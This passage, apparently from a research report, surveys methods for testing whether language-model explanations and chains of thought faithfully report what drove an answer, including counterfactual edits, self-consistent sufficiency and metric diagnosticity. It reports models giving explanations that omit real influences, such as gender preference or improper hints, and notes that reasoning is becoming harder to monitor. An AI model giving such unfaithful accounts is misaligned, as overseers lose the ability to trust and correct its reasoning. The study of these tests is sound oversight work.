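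The method's main advantage is that it identifies what an explanation leaves out. Matton and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler case, in which GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

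The method assumes that each concept can change without affecting the rest. If a chat message in the outage logs also mentions release 41, removing the deployment log may not change the answer, even though the model relies on information about the release. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) separately measures how necessary and how sufficient each factor is for a model's answer. A factor is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the answer, and sufficient to the extent that the answer stays the same when only that factor remains. If the logs mentioned release 41 twice, neither mention would be necessary, but either might be sufficient. Models had to pick the three most important factors from a fixed list. Their rankings partly agreed with the measurements, but their picks were not reliably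 the three strongest factors by either measure.

### Self-consistent sufficiency

Sufficiency is easy to define for an explanation that highlights parts of the input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a lower value is better:

loss = model's score for its answer with the full input − its score with only the highlighted parts

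If the model gives release 41 a probability of 0.80 with all the logs and 0.75 with the deployment log alone, the loss is 0.05, so the deployment log is nearly sufficient. But a written explanation doesn't select parts of the input to keep or remove.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, get around this by having the model invent new inputs. Their score, SCSuff, stands for self-consistent sufficiency. Their conference slides show the procedure:

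1. The model answers a question and explains the answer.
2. The same model reads the explanation and writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. The model answers these new inputs.
4. A program compares the new answers with the original ones.

If the explanation contains everything that mattered, the answers should be similar. For the outage record, the model would write other sets of logs in which a new release exhausts the servers' memory. If it diagnosed some of those outages differently, something missing from the record must have affected the diagnosis.

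The result depends on which inputs the comparison includes. Suppose the model identifies the latest release as the cause only when the deployment log comes first, and the explanation omits the order. The explanation looks sufficient if the log comes first in every input, but insufficient if it comes last in half of them. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath prove that this can happen whenever the answer varies among inputs with the same explanation. They use the model's own inputs because these reflect how the model interprets the explanation.

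In the experiments, explanations were generally insufficient, and the score was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy. Unlike the hint test, this method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which influence the explanation might leave out. But it assumes that the invented inputs are varied enough to expose that influence. The outage record states its conclusion, so the model might write logs that point to a faulty release and then give the same diagnosis. The record could then get a high score even if the original diagnosis depended on the order of the logs.

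### Tests that disagree

If these tests all measured the same property, they would mostly agree on which explanations are faithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two faithfulness metrics on explanations from four models and six sets of questions.

The first metric averages three checks: whether questions about the explanation can be answered from its text, whether rewriting it to support another answer changes the model's prediction, and whether the model detects when important words are missing from the input. The second metric tests whether the model changes its answer when it is shown, in a new session, a copy of the explanation slightly edited to support a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

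The two metrics gave opposite results for about half of the explanations, which is as often as two coin tosses would differ. Part of the disagreement may come from the cut-off. Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful on the first metric if its score was in the top quarter. If the second metric had passed three quarters of the explanations, the two would have disagreed on at least half even if they had ranked all explanations in the same order. The result still shows that a company can't substitute one metric for the other, and Dhaini and colleagues recommend reporting such disagreement as measurement uncertainty.

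The second metric also has a problem when a model changes its answer to match almost any edited explanation. If the engineers rewrote the outage record to blame the database and the model's diagnosis changed to match, they would learn that an explanation can change the diagnosis, but not whether the original explanation had produced the original diagnosis.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects more generally that tests of a model's written output alone can show whether the model is self-consistent, but not how it works internally. Methods such as Distributional Semantics Tracing examine internal states, but their interpretations of those states still need validation.

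*Breaking the Chain* (2026) shows how to make a consistency check stricter when a model first fills in a structured record and then decides. A program computes which decision the record implies. If the model's decision matches, the two are consistent, but the model may have used a shortcut and ignored the record. So the researchers edit the record and check whether the decision changes accordingly:

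strong faithfulness = cases that match both before and after the edit / all cases

In the outage example, the engineers could change the field for the most recent release from 41 to 42. If the model still named release 41 as the cause, its diagnosis didn't depend on that field.

### Testing the tests

Running each metric on explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful could settle these disagreements. Such explanations are hard to find, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025) constructed them in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They changed the information available to a model, either by putting a false fact in its instructions or by altering its parameters.

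For example, one copy of the model learns that Berlin is the capital of France, and another learns that it is London. Both answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin should be faithful for the first copy, and one that mentions London should not. A good metric, applied to the first copy, should give the Berlin explanation a higher score:

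diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

Random scores would achieve 0.5. The table shows the results for metrics of chains of thought on this kind of fact-checking question.

| What the metric does | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Cuts the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Inserts mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 |
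| Rephrases the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| Compares which words of the input influenced the answer and the explanation | 0.559 | 0.598 |

Only rephrasing scored above 0.5 for both models on all four tasks, but only five of its eight results were significantly better than chance. On multi-step reasoning questions, no metric did significantly better than chance.

The first row matters for the argument about incompleteness because it covers the filler-token test, which replaces the reasoning with dots. Zaman and Srivastava later used this test to defend chains of thought against the hint test. Here its results range from very good for one model to worse than chance for another of similar size, so passing it is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

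Some other metrics scored close to zero. These metrics give only a pass or a fail, and a tie between the two explanations counts as a failure. A metric that passed both explanations every time would score 0 without ever rating the wrong one higher, so a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean a metric did worse than chance.

The test also depends on the edits working. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. It nearly always did for the fact-checking questions, but less than half the time for a task about analogies, so the low scores on that task may partly reflect failed edits. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations from templates instead of letting the models explain themselves, and used small models for the main results.

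### Reading explanations anyway

An explanation can still be useful even if it doesn't report what drove the answer, because readers can check its claims for errors if they are specific enough. For example, an engineer who reads that release 41 exhausted the memory can look up the memory readings and discover that the claim is false, whether or not it influenced the diagnosis.

Incomplete explanations can also reveal a hidden influence when there are many of them. Suppose a model relies on an improper hint in ten cases and independently mentions it 25% of the time. The chance that at least one explanation mentions the hint is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%. At a rate of 2%, as in Anthropic's experiment with rewarded hints, the chance would be only 18%. A mention is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a single explanation without one is very weak evidence that there is no problem.

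Explanations can also help people predict what a model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a useful test of explanations should measure this. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a related question. Across 18 models, with other language models as the observers, the explanations eliminated up to a third of the prediction errors. If Model B's explanation leads the engineers to expect that it will blame release 42 next week, and it does, they have learned something true about the model, and also that they should not trust its diagnoses.

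It is uncertain how long chains of thought will remain this informative. Anthropic suggested that harder problems might force models to write down what they rely on, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.
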